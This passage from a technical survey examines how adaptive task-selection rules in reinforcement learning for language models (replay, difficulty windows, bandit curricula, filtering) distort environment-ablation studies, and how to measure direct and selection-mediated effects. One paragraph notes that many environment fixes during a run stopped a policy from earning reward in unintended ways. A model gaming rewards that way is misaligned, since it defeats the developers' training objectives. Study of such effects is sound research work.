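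Zarov and colleagues used the method to choose tasks for training their teams of agents. They had no value function, so they scored each task by the size of the advantages in its rollout groups. The score is a running average that gives the newest group 80% of the weight. A group with identical rewards counts as zero, so it cuts the task's score to a fifth of its previous value. They set the temperature to 1 and gave staleness 5% of the probability, so sampling was much less concentrated than in the Procgen experiments.

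Their system first chose an environment and then a task within it, so removing an environment would not directly raise the ranking of tasks in other environments. It also drew every unseen task in an environment before replaying any. The run trained on 30,509 of about 2.2 million tasks, so the largest environments almost certainly never ran out of unseen tasks and never began replay.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) combined replay with a language model that writes new levels for Craftax, a survival game. They scored each level by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. The language model starts from a parent level that the policy completes at least half the time, but only if the policy completes each of the parent's existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. The policy's performance therefore influences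 which levels exist, as well as which ones it practices. Two runs that differ in one environment could each end up with levels that have no counterpart in the other.

### Training on a different mix from the one in use

A replay rule changes the mix of tasks, and the new mix can differ from the one the policy will face after training. This matters most when a task is ambiguous. Suppose that requests contain dates such as 03/04, and that the day comes first in 80% of real cases, so the best guess is day-first. A value function that cannot tell the cases apart predicts a success rate of 0.8, so its error is 0.2 when the guess is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. A rule that favors large errors replays the month-first cases until they dominate, and the policy learns to guess month-first even though no environment in the run has a reward that favors that habit.

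To prevent such a shift, Mitsides and colleagues spend a fixed 20% of each update's simulation budget on the original game.

*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) trained language models on one set of mathematics problems using several selection rules. Rules with similar amounts of learning signal produced different strengths on outside tests, and no rule was best on all of them. Dynamic sampling did poorly on Chinese mathematics tests. The researchers suspect this is because the original code fills the batch first come, first served and skips the surplus, which can exclude rare kinds of problem disproportionately. When they steered their own method toward problems resembling a chosen test, the learning signal stayed similar but the pattern of test results changed. This second experiment is better evidence because it deliberately changed the mix of problems.

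### Difficulty windows that only move up

Some environments can generate problems at any difficulty, for example by asking the policy to sort longer lists. A selection rule can then adjust the difficulty within an environment instead of choosing among fixed tasks. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 such environments. For each one the system stores a window of difficulty levels, from ℓ to h, which starts with both ends at zero. Training then proceeds as follows:

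1. The system picks an environment uniformly at random, picks a level uniformly from its window, and generates a problem.
2. If the problem is at the top level h, the system adds the policy's attempts to one counter and its correct attempts to another.
3. Once the number of attempts passes a set minimum, the system checks the accuracy. If it is at least 90%, h rises by one. The system then resets both counters, whether or not h has risen.
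4. If the window now holds more levels than a set limit, ℓ rises too, and the easiest level drops out.

Neither end of the window ever moves down, so luck can have permanent effects. Suppose the check happens every 100 attempts and the policy's true accuracy is 85%. If the attempts are independent, the policy still reaches 90% in about one check out of ten, so the window moves up after about ten checks on average, even if the policy does not improve.

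A temporary boost from another environment has the same effect. If the boost lifts accuracy past the threshold during a single check, the environment being checked generates harder problems from then on, even if the policy later forgets the skill. The policy can then get stuck, failing every problem in the window with no easier ones to practice on.

Zeng and colleagues also use dynamic sampling. The windows keep many environments at a difficulty where groups have mixed results, which makes the environments' shares of the trained data more even. Environments that are too hard even at level zero still lose places in the training batch.

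With 400 environments, each competes only weakly with the others for places in the batch. Removing one gives each of the others 0.25% more candidate groups. Even if the removed environment held five times its nominal share of the batch, the others would get only about 1.3% more places.

Each environment's difficulty window has its own counters, but all the windows depend on the same policy. Suppose an arithmetic environment raises the policy's accuracy on level 5 of a scheduling environment from 87% to 91%. The scheduling window then moves up promptly, whereas in a run without arithmetic it moves up only when a check passes by chance. The logs may show the same number of scheduling groups in both runs even though the groups contain different problems, so an investigator has to compare the windows as well as the counts.

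Training on all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six reasoning tests by 3.37 points, after the model had stopped improving on its original data. Continuing on the original data raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times the compute. That comparison changed both the problems and the selection rule. In a more controlled test, four models trained on 256 environments with either moving difficulty windows or a fixed difficulty range from 0 to 20, and the moving windows did better each time. After 400 steps, the upper ends of the windows ranged from 0 to 12, so much of the fixed range was too hard. A fixed range suited to each environment might have done better.

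Zeng and colleagues also trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each set containing the smaller ones. For all four models, accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose as the set grew. This is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show how much any particular environment contributed.

### A scheduler that can also step down

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from the company Zyphra that trained on the same 400 environments in one stage of its reinforcement learning. The scheduler keeps a current difficulty d for each environment and can change it after a single group of 16 attempts. It raises d by one if more than 70% of the attempts (at least 12) succeed, and lowers d by one if all 16 fail. The system generates attempts in parallel with training and some arrive late, so the scheduler counts only groups generated at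 the current difficulty.

The binomial formula shows how this behaves when all problems at a given difficulty have the same pass rate.

| Pass rate at difficulty d | Chance that d rises | Chance that d falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0% | 18.5% |
| 0.2 | about 0% | 2.8% |
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | about 0% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | about 0% |

Between pass rates of roughly 0.2 and 0.5, the difficulty seldom changes, so removing another environment could lower the pass rate from 0.45 to 0.3 without affecting the difficulty for a long time. Outside that range, the scheduler adjusts the difficulty within a few groups. Unlike the windows of Zeng and colleagues, it can reverse a step that happened by chance.

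The starting difficulty also carries influence between stages of training. Before the new stage begins, Washbourne and colleagues take the model from the end of the previous stage, which trained mainly on mathematics and puzzles, and search for the difficulty at which it solves half the problems in each environment. An environment in the previous stage can therefore change the starting difficulty of all 400 environments in the new stage, even though it supplies no tasks there. Later adjustments have limited time to correct this, because a stage of 400 steps with 128 tasks per step gives each environment about 128 groups.

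The sampler gives the highest weight to the environments it has sampled least, which evens out how often it picks each one. Their shares of the training batch may still differ, because Washbourne and colleagues also used dynamic sampling.

### Problems that leave for good

*ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) applies a more drastic rule to a fixed set of mathematics problems. The policy attempts each problem eight times. If at least seven attempts succeed, the system permanently removes the problem from training. If one to four succeed, the problem enters the batch. If five or six succeed, the system skips the problem for that step but keeps it in the pool.

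A problem can be removed on the results of a single group, and the removal is permanent. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 has a 3.5% chance of removal at each visit, or 30% over ten visits. At a pass rate of 0.7, the chance is 26% per visit and 95% over ten. So an environment that briefly raises the policy's pass rate on these problems from 0.5 to 0.7 can remove much of the pool. Without that environment, the problems would stay in training longer and the policy would get more practice on them.

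The published definition counts every attempt that earned the highest reward in its group as a success, whatever that reward was. Eight wrong answers with the same reward would therefore all count as successes, and the system would remove a problem that the policy had never solved. Zhang and Stratos write that problems too hard early in training can return later, so their code may treat this case differently. An investigator should check the code, because a different rule would leave very different problems in the pool.

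Zhang and Stratos report that permanent removal was sufficient in their setting, but they give no comparison that isolates its effect. They did test the upper limit on successes in the batch. With a limit of half, their method averaged 63.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 58.9% when it excluded only uniform groups. The same change made almost no difference to *DAPO*, which scored 61.5% and 61.8%.

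### Bandit curricula

Another family of rules sets how much training each domain gets, such as mathematics, code or logic puzzles. These rules treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines, or arms, by playing them. Here, each domain is an arm. After training on a domain, the system computes a score for it, updates a running estimate, and samples domains with high estimates more often. All the domains share one training budget, so more training for one means less for the rest.

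The Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), a method from 2025, uses the average absolute advantage as its score. With binary rewards and the GRPO formula, a group with pass rate p has an average absolute advantage of 2√(p(1 − p)). This equals 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.6 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when all attempts in the group pass or all fail. SEC therefore favors the same intermediate pass rates as the filters, but it acts on whole domains and takes past scores into account.

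*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared SEC with random sampling and with its own method on six domains. Each update moved a domain's estimate 30% of the way toward its newest score, so an old score lost half its weight after about two updates. But SEC updates a domain's estimate only when it samples that domain. If a domain comes up in 5% of steps, two updates take 40 steps on average, so an unlucky low estimate can persist.

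The SEC run began with 30 steps that took the domains in turn. Soon afterwards the score for science questions spiked, and by about step 60 SEC was drawing half its samples from science, which remained the largest domain for the rest of the run. A difference in one domain's scores around step 40 could thus redirect half the training samples. On a small Qwen model, SEC averaged 32.1% across the tests, against 31.8% for random sampling. On a small Llama model it did worse than random sampling, at 28.5% against 29.2%, and varied more between runs.

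Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, the Transfer-Aware Curriculum (TAC), which also accounts for whether training on one domain helps the others. TAC keeps a compressed running average of each domain's gradient direction and computes the cosine similarity between every pair. A domain's transfer score is its average similarity to the other domains, rescaled so that the lowest domain is near 0 and the highest near 1. TAC then combines this score with the advantage score, giving the transfer score 80% of the weight. It averaged 33.9% on the Qwen model and 31.3% on the Llama model, the best result on both.

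This makes each domain's score depend on which other domains are in the run. Suppose the average similarities are 0.10 for tables, 0.06 for logic, 0.04 for science and 0.00 for mathematics. After rescaling, the scores are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If an investigator removes mathematics and the other averages stay the same, science becomes the lowest and its score falls from 0.4 to 0. At the paper's settings, once the estimates catch up, science's chance of selection relative to tables falls by about 31%, even if the policy's performance on science hasn't changed. In practice the averages would change too, since each one would no longer include mathematics.

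Yang and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that training on one domain affects pass rates in others. They trained the model on one domain at a time and tested it on all six. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. Any rule that responds to pass rates on simulation tasks would therefore act differently after training on tables than after training on mathematics.

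A large advantage shows that the attempts differed in reward, but not that the policy is improving, so *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a domain's average absolute advantage by one plus its normalized progress. Progress is the slope of the domain's mean reward over recent steps, divided by the sum of the absolute slopes of all domains. If three domains have slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, their multipliers are 1.6, 1.2 and 1.2. Removing the first domain raises the other two multipliers to 1.5, although neither domain is improving any faster.

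PAC keeps a mean and an uncertainty for the value of each domain. For every task in the batch, it draws a random value from each domain's distribution and picks the domain with the largest. On a mixture of mathematics, code and logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% with PAC, 47.2% with SEC and 43.5% with random sampling. Without the progress term, PAC kept choosing logic puzzles after their rewards had stopped rising. SEC's results suggest that such allocation can matter a lot. Its accuracy on one mathematics test was 53.5%, against 72.7% for random sampling. But with a 32-billion-parameter model, SEC scored 82.0% on that test and random sampling 64.8%, so a rule may not have the same side effects in a larger model.

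Zarov and colleagues chose among their 147 environments with a sampler that has an unusually long memory. It tracks the trend g in each environment's mean reward and samples in proportion to exp(|g|/0.1). At each step, g keeps 99.3% of its old value and adds 0.7% of the latest change in reward, measured in standard deviations and capped at six. If g starts at zero, a single change at the cap raises the environment's sampling weight by 52%. The weight would still be 23% higher after another 100 steps, half the length of the 200-step run.

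The sampler uses the absolute value of the reward trend, so an environment whose reward is falling gets as much training as one whose reward is rising at the same rate. This helps when the policy is forgetting a skill, but rewards can also change for reasons unrelated to learning. During the run, Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, many of them to stop the policy from earning reward in unintended ways. A fix that lowered an environment's reward would have temporarily increased that environment's share of training.

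Results on one problem can also change how often others are sampled. McKenzie and colleagues arrange problems in a tree by the similarity of the model's internal representations of them. When the policy attempts a problem, the system updates its estimates for that problem and every branch above it, which changes the chance of selecting neighboring problems the policy has not yet attempted. If two environments contain similar problems, results in one can therefore alter sampling in the other before the policy changes.

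### The rules side by side

In the table, a shared budget means extra training on one environment directly reduces training on the others. Where the table lists none, environments can still affect each other through the policy.

| Rule | Signal used | Shared budget? | Stored between steps | How selection changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling in *DAPO* | Results of the current group | Yes | Nothing | Smoothly on average, with pass rates |
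| Level replay of Jiang and colleagues | Error in predicted reward | If one ranking covers several environments | Score and last use of each level | In jumps at low temperature |
| Difficulty windows of Zeng and colleagues | Accuracy at the top difficulty | Only for places in the batch | Window and two counters per environment | In steps, upward only |
| Scheduler of Washbourne and colleagues | Pass rate of one group | Yes, but the sampler evens out the draws | Difficulty and sampling record per environment | In steps, up or down |
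| Permanent removal by Zhang and Stratos | Successes in one group | If environments share a pool | List of removed problems | In irreversible jumps |
| SEC | Size of advantages | Yes | Running estimate per domain | Smoothly |
| TAC of Yang and colleagues | Size of advantages and similarity of gradients | Yes | Estimates and gradient directions per domain | Smoothly, but removing a domain rescales the others |
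| PAC of Yu and colleagues | Size of advantages and reward trend | Yes | Recent results, with an estimate and its uncertainty | Smoothly, but removing a domain rescales the others |
| Environment sampler of Zarov and colleagues | Absolute reward trend | Yes | Trend over about 140 steps | Smoothly and slowly |
| Problem tree of McKenzie and colleagues | Variance of rewards | Yes | Estimates for problems and branches | Smoothly, spreading to similar problems |

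## Choosing which effect of an environment to measure

Under any of these selection rules, removing one environment can change how much the policy trains on the others. Whether to include that indirect effect in the measurement depends on the question. A developer planning the next run wants to know the total effect of removing the environment, including this indirect effect. Someone asking whether the model learned a habit from the environment wants to exclude effects that occur only because the rule chooses different tasks from the other environments after the removal.

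### Three effects of one removal

Let e be 1 for a run with the environment and 0 for a run without it. S(e) is the schedule that the selection rule produces for the other environments. Y(e, s) is the rate of the behavior in the finished model, averaged over repeated runs, when the other environments follow schedule s. The original run gives Y(1, S(1)), and ordinary leave-one-out retraining gives Y(0, S(0)).

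| Effect of the removal | Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(0, S(0)) − Y(1, S(1)) | Should we drop this environment from the next run? |
| Direct | Y(0, S(1)) − Y(1, S(1)) | Did it teach this behavior? |
| Selection-mediated | Y(0, S(0)) − Y(0, S(1)) | How much of the change came from the selection rule's response? |

A positive value means that the behavior is more common without the environment. The direct and selection-mediated effects add up to the total effect because Y(0, S(1)) cancels. That term comes from a run that removes the environment but keeps the schedule that tasks from the other environments followed when it was present. No selection rule would normally produce this schedule after the removal, so an experimenter has to impose it.

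The total effect is a reliable guide to the next run only if that run keeps the same selection rule and the same other environments. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a medical example. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. Its total effect therefore depends on how likely the women taking it were to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a biological relationship that carries over to other populations. The direct effect of an environment should likewise carry over better to a run with a different filter, but it is still a rough guide because what a policy learns from one environment can depend on the rest of its training.

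The earlier example of environments A, B and C shows how far the total and direct effects can differ. C had about 45 of the 512 groups in a batch when A was in the run and 106 when it wasn't. Suppose each group from C adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate of some unwanted habit, and groups from A and B don't affect it. One batch then adds about 4.5 points with A in the run and 10.6 points without it.

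The total effect of removing A is about +6 points, which makes A look protective. If C still supplies 45 groups with mixed results after A is removed, the habit stays at 4.5 points, so the direct effect is zero and all six points are selection-mediated. A developer who has to keep this filter and this mixture would be right to keep A. But A's tasks don't discourage the habit, so adding them to a run in which C's schedule is fixed would not reduce it.

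### Which schedule to hold fixed

Pearl distinguishes natural from controlled direct effects. Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when the experimenter sets the same aspirin dose for everyone. The two can differ. If patients take aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not.

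The direct effect in the table is a natural direct effect because it uses the original run's schedule. A developer who plans to give every environment a fixed share would learn more from a controlled direct effect at those shares. The ratio-preserving sampler of Ramesh and colleagues could keep those shares fixed, but not the individual tasks.

Natural effects are difficult to measure in people. Pearl explains that an experimenter would have to observe the same patients with and without the treatment to know how much aspirin each would take. These effects are easier to measure in training runs because a developer can log the schedule of one run and impose it on another.

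*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) splits the total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect in two ways, depending on which of the two changes comes first. Suppose A's updates do partly suppress the habit, so that each of C's groups adds 0.05 points with A in the run and 0.1 points without it.

| | C has 45 groups | C has 106 groups |
|---|---|---|
| With A | 2.25 points | 5.3 points |
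| Without A | 4.5 points | 10.6 points |

The total effect, from the top left to the bottom right, is 8.35 points. Removing A first and then letting the schedule change gives a direct effect of 2.25 points and a selection-mediated effect of 6.1. Changing the schedule first gives a selection-mediated effect of 3.05 and a direct effect of 5.3. The two orders agree when the effects add, as in a linear system, but here A changes how much each of C's groups matters.

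The first order matches the definitions above and is more practical, because the second needs a run in which A's 297 groups are added to a full batch from B and C. With either order, a reported direct effect is hard to interpret unless the author states which schedule stayed fixed.

### Selection is a mediator

Saying that the selection rule "confounds" the ablation suggests the wrong remedy. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) compare six possible definitions. All of them require that the variable precede the cause under study or, in a more general version, that the cause not affect the variable. They favor a definition under which the variable must also belong to some minimal set of variables such that controlling for that set removes the bias.

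Model size could be a confounder in this sense. If a company had left A out of only its small models, and small models were more prone to the habit, a comparison of its models would wrongly attribute the effect of size to the missing environment. The changed schedule is a mediator rather than a confounder, because removing A changed the schedule, which in turn affects the behavior.

Careful retraining deals with confounding. If runs differ only in whether they include A, the difference between them, averaged over many random seeds, is an unbiased estimate of A's total effect, even when a selection rule chooses the tasks. It would be a mistake, though, to read the six points as a measure of what A's tasks teach.

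Statistical adjustment, the standard treatment for a confounder, can make an estimate worse. *Regression and Causality* (2020) warns that conditioning on a mediator blocks the indirect path, biasing an estimate of the total effect. An analyst might have records of many runs, each with a different subset of environments, and fit a regression that predicts the habit from the presence of A and the number of groups from C. In the original example, the coefficient on A would be zero. That is the correct direct effect, but a developer who used it to decide whether to drop A would be wrong by six points.

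Adjustment does not reliably give the direct effect either. A policy that becomes good at C's tasks early in a run will get more groups from C, and the same skill might also directly make the habit more or less common. The number of C's groups then partly reflects skill, and the regression can wrongly attribute some of the resulting difference to A. To recover a natural direct effect under Pearl's conditions, the analyst must account for common causes of this kind. Nobody has a complete list of what affects both a language model's pass rates and its habits, so imposing the schedule by experiment is safer.

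### Why single effects do not add up

Causal analysis usually assumes no interference, meaning that one individual's treatment does not affect another's outcome. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates this with breastfeeding. One baby's weight does not normally depend on whether another baby is breastfed, but it might in crowded conditions, because children who were not breastfed may have weaker immunity and expose others to infection.

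Environments that compete for places in a batch interfere with each other in this sense. The table shows what happens to the habit when an investigator removes different sets of environments from the original example, with pass rates unchanged.

| Removed | Groups from C | Habit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 4.5 points | – |
| A | 106 | 10.6 points | +6.1 |
| B | 67 | 6.7 points | +2.2 |
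| C | 0 | 0 points | −4.5 |
| A and B | 512 | 51.2 points | +46.7 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 points | −4.5 |

The separate effects of removing A and B add up to 8.3 points, but removing both adds 46.7. For A and C, the separate effects add up to +1.6, but removing both changes the result by −4.5. The effects don't add up entirely because of the competition for places, since the example makes the habit exactly proportional to C's groups. No real habit would keep growing at 0.1 points per group up to 51 points.

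*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) describes both patterns in ordinary linear regression, where there is no selection rule. It uses "amplification" for cases where removing a set has a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each member alone, and "cancellation" for cases where removing a set has a smaller effect than removing only part of it.

Redundancy is also a common reason that the separate effects of environments do not add up to their combined effect in fixed datasets. If two environments both reward boxed answers, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the model lose the habit of boxing. Effects that do not add up are therefore not evidence that a selection rule was responsible.

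Methods that estimate influence from gradients can hide all of this. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that standard influence functions use a first-order approximation, so the estimated effect of a group is always the sum of its members' effects. The effects measured by exact retraining need not add up this way. Their method adds a term for each pair of examples that measures whether the two change the target in similar ways. Across six combinations of dataset and model, its estimates followed the results of retraining substantially better. All six used fixed datasets, so the extra term measures overlap in what the model learns from the examples and does not cover competition for places.

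Because of competition, a first-order estimate understates the effect of removing A. Let Z be the fraction of all candidate groups that survive the filter, which is the denominator of the earlier formula for trained share. As long as pass rates stay the same, A affects C's count only through Z. Reducing A's weight by 1% gives C about 0.26 more groups. Multiplying by 100 to estimate the effect of full removal gives 26 more groups and a 2.6-point rise in the habit, less than half the true rise of 6.1 points.

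In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) model a similar structure, in which a policy given to some traders affects the others only by moving market prices, much as A affects C only through Z. They measure a direct effect with prices fixed and an indirect effect through prices. The sum of these effects approximates the effect of treating everyone, but again only to first order.

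*Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that "direct" and "indirect" mean different things in research on interference and research on mediation. In spillover studies, a direct effect is what a person's own treatment does to that person, and an indirect effect is what other people's treatment does to someone untreated. An environment ablation has only one outcome, the finished model, and the terms describe two routes by which the same environment affects it.

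### Replay, recollection and the future data law

So far, only the schedule has been held fixed or left free to change. The policy's attempts can be treated the same way, and Rege gives the most general analysis of what follows from that choice.

In Rege's model, a learner in state θₜ encounters an interaction zₜ at each round t and then updates its state. For a language model, an interaction would be a task together with the policy's attempts and their scores. The distribution of zₜ may depend on the learner's state and the history so far. Each update has a weight, where 1 is normal training and 0 means the learner encounters the interaction but learns nothing from it.

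The influence of an interaction is the rate at which some final measurement F changes as the interaction's weight moves from 1 to 1 + ε. Rege attributes effects to a particular occurrence of a task, because the same task can affect the learner differently at step 20 and at step 200.

Both counterfactuals keep the history h up to and including round t. The changed learner then trains on the logged data under replay and on new data under recollection, which Rege takes as the main target. Let c be one possible continuation after round t, let Q(c) be its probability given h, and let F(c) be the measurement at the end of it. All of these can depend on ε, and the expected result under recollection is the sum of Q(c) · F(c) over all continuations. The product rule gives its rate of change at ε = 0:

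influence under recollection = Σ_c Q(c) · F′(c) + Σ_c Q′(c) · F(c)

The first sum is the average influence under replay. The second comes from the change in the future data law, the probability of each possible continuation. The second sum is zero if changing the weight doesn't change the probabilities of the data the learner meets. It is also zero if every continuation leads to the same final measurement, because the changes in probability must sum to zero. It is large when the changed weight makes the learner more likely to meet data that lead to a very different final measurement.

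These two terms do not correspond to the direct and selection-mediated effects. The direct effect fixes the tasks but lets the policy attempt them again.

| Comparison | Later tasks | Later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | As logged | As logged |
| Direct effect | As logged | New |
| Total effect | Chosen again by the rule | New |

The second sum includes both new attempts and new tasks, so part of it belongs to the direct effect. The sampling effect that Liu and colleagues estimate includes new attempts but not changes in which tasks are chosen. Hu and colleagues avoid the second sum by measuring influence within a single training round, where the data are already fixed.

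Giving an environment zero weight also differs from removing it. Suppose a developer extended Rege's idea from one occurrence to a whole environment and gave every group from A a weight of zero. The policy would learn nothing from A, but A's groups would still occupy 297 places in the batch, C would still have 45, and the habit would stay at 4.5 points. Zero weights therefore capture the changes in selection that follow from what the policy learns from A, but not those that follow from freeing A's places in the batch. In this example, freeing those places accounts for the entire total effect.

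### What replay leaves out

Rege's insufficiency theorem shows that more replay data cannot, in general, recover the second sum. An investigator might know the original probability of every possible continuation and exactly how the final measurement for each one would respond to any change in the weight. Two systems can still agree on all of this and differ in their influence under recollection.

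The proof needs only two rounds. After the first, the learner's state θ equals ε. The second round produces a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)) and otherwise a 0, and this result is the final measurement. In the original run θ is zero, so the probability is one half for any γ. Under replay, the second-round result is already in the log, so changing the weight has no effect on it and the influence is zero. Under recollection, the influence is γ/4. Deleting the first update (ε = −1) changes the probability of a 1 from 50% to 2% if γ is 4, and to 98% if γ is −4.

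Rege notes that the second-round result can equally well be the context the learner faces, which for a language model is the task. In that version, γ describes a selection rule: it sets how strongly, and in which direction, the choice of the next task responds to the learner. The log of the original run looks the same for every value of γ.

Replay can also give an influence with the wrong sign. Rege proves this with a two-armed bandit. The learner pulls arm 1 with probability p and arm 0 otherwise, and each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1. A reward of 1 from arm 1 raises log(p/(1 − p)) by η/p, where η is the step size, and a reward of 1 from arm 0 lowers it by η/(1 − p).

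Suppose p starts at 1/4. The first pull is arm 1, it gives a reward, and the step size is such that p becomes exactly 1/2. In the second round, η is 1.5, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one 95% of the time. The final measurement is p after the second round.

If the second pull is arm 1, p ends at 0.953. Giving the first payment slightly more weight raises p before the second pull, but it also shrinks the second step, because that step is divided by p. With a step size above 1, the second step shrinks by more than p had risen, so on this fixed log the final p falls slightly. If the second pull is arm 0 and it pays, p ends at 0.047. A higher p before that pull makes the downward step larger, so the final p again falls. Averaged over the possible second rounds, Rege's formulas give an influence of −0.017 under replay.

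Under recollection, the learner pulls again. The extra weight makes it more likely to pull arm 1 in the second round, which leads to a final p near 0.953 instead of 0.047. The influence is +0.225. An investigator who relied on replay would conclude that the first reward made the learner less likely to pull arm 1, when it actually made the learner more likely to.

Rege's main text attributes the change of sign to a pull that gave no reward, but in this bandit such a pull leaves p unchanged, and the proof uses a pull that gave a reward. The example also depends on a very large step, and Rege shows that the gap closes quickly as steps get smaller.

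### When a log is enough

The original log does determine the influence under recollection in the important case where the learner affects the future only through its actions. Each interaction consists of a context x, an action a and a reward r, which for a language model are the task, the attempt and its score. The condition means that, given the history so far, neither the distribution of tasks nor the score of a given attempt depends on the learner's current state.

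Under this condition, Rege shows that the probability of a continuation under the changed learner is its original probability multiplied by

Λ = Πₛ π′(aₛ | xₛ) / π(aₛ | xₛ)

where π is the original policy at step s and π′ is the changed one. The factors for tasks and scores are the same for both learners, so they cancel. The investigator can then average over original data, weighting each continuation by Λ, without having the changed policy generate anything. This requires a known update rule and a final measurement that the data can determine. It also requires overlap, which means that the original learner had some chance of producing every continuation that the changed learner could produce.

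A run with a schedule written in advance meets the condition on actions, because the schedule supplies the tasks and the scoring program treats an attempt the same way whichever policy made it. A selection rule can break the condition because it makes the tasks depend on the learner. With dynamic sampling, for example, the chance that the next group in the training batch comes from C is 9% if the policy's pass rate on C is 0.02 and 27% if it is 0.10, so the factor for tasks no longer cancels. Rege proves that when tasks depend on the learner in an unknown way, the original data cannot determine the influence, even if the investigator knows the update rule and the policy. The proof reuses the two-round example, with the task as the second-round result.

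A developer is usually in a better position, because someone at the company wrote the selection rule. Dynamic sampling depends on the learner only through the scores of its attempts. If the system logs every candidate group, including those it discards, the candidates come from a fixed random draw and the filter is a known calculation on logged scores, so the condition on actions holds again.

If the log contains only admitted groups, the investigator must also multiply each group's weight by Z/Z′, the fraction of candidates admitted under the original policy divided by the fraction admitted under the changed one. Difficulty windows and schedulers that use only logged scores can be handled like the filter. Rules that use the policy's gradients or a value function are harder to handle because the investigator has to recompute those quantities for the changed learner.

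Knowing the rule does not provide data on tasks that never entered training. A task from C has a 15% chance of producing a mixed group each time the system draws it, so after five draws there is a 45% chance that it has never been in a batch. Even if the system kept the discarded groups, they would almost certainly contain only failures. A policy with a pass rate of 0.10 on that task would produce a mixed group more than half the time, but the log has no successful attempt to reweight, so it contains no evidence of what the policy would have learned from one.

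Permanently removing problems creates a similar gap. Once a problem leaves Zhang and Stratos's pool, the log contains no later attempts at it, although a policy that had learned more slowly would still be practicing it. The log also contains no attempts at difficulty levels that a window never reached.

Estimation software may not reveal such gaps. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), which concerns AI systems that retrieve stored memories, observes that attribution methods fitted to logs return a number for every source, whether or not the log determines it. In that setting, one can tell from the log's counts alone which attributions it determines, before computing any estimate. For a training run, a sensible first check is to count how many tasks in each environment never entered a batch and how many never produced a success.

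## Removing an environment: what to hold fixed

When the log of a run can't settle what an environment did, an investigator has to train again. The removal may take one line in a configuration file, but it leaves empty places in every batch. Either other tasks fill them or the batch shrinks, and that choice decides which effect the new run measures. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fix the measurement of the behavior, including the test prompts and the scoring, before any new run starts.
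2. Repeat the original configuration with new random seeds to learn how much the behavior varies by chance.
3. Decide which budget the runs with and without the environment will share.
4. Choose a design that isolates the effect in question.
5. Log every candidate group in every run, including those that the filter discards.
6. Compare the trained shares of the remaining environments, and only then compare the behavior.

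### Matching the budget

Two runs can have the same number of optimizer steps, admitted groups, rollouts or generated tokens, but rarely all four. In the earlier example, environments A, B and C had pass rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.02, and the filter refilled each batch to 512 groups. The table shows how long the run without A lasts for every 100 steps of the original run, if pass rates stay constant. The row for tokens assumes that attempts at A's tasks are four times as long as attempts at B's and C's.

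| What the two runs share | Steps without A | Candidate groups | Groups from C in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original run, with A) | 100 | 89,800 | 4,500 |
| Optimizer steps or admitted groups | 100 | 142,500 | 10,600 |
| Rollouts | 63 | 89,800 | 6,700 |
| Tokens generated | 126 | 179,500 | 13,400 |
| Training groups from B and C | 42 | 59,800 | 4,500 |

If the run without the environment is matched to the original on optimizer steps, it uses 59% more rollouts. Matching on rollouts instead gives it 37% fewer updates, and matching on tokens gives C three times its original training. Only the last row keeps the total practice on B and C unchanged, but it uses 58% fewer updates. Matching steps also matches admitted groups here, because the filter refills the batch. Without refilling, runs with equal steps can train on different numbers of groups.

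The choice of which budget to hold fixed can reverse a conclusion. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on household tasks, online shopping and database queries. One of their selection rules generated 128 groups per step and trained on the 64 with the most varied rewards, taking the environments in turn. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this rule averaged 57.3% across the three environments, while ordinary GRPO averaged 51.6% with 64 groups per step and 57.9% with 128. The rule scores 5.7 points higher than GRPO when both train on the same number of groups, but 0.6 points lower when both generate the same number of rollouts.

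Removing an environment can also make training less varied, even when the total number of rollouts is held fixed. *DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to work as a courier in simulated cities. With 2,400 rollouts in every run, training on eight city maps produced 61% more income than training on one. If performance drops after an environment is removed and its rollouts go to the others, the cause may therefore be the lost variety rather than the loss of anything specific that environment taught.

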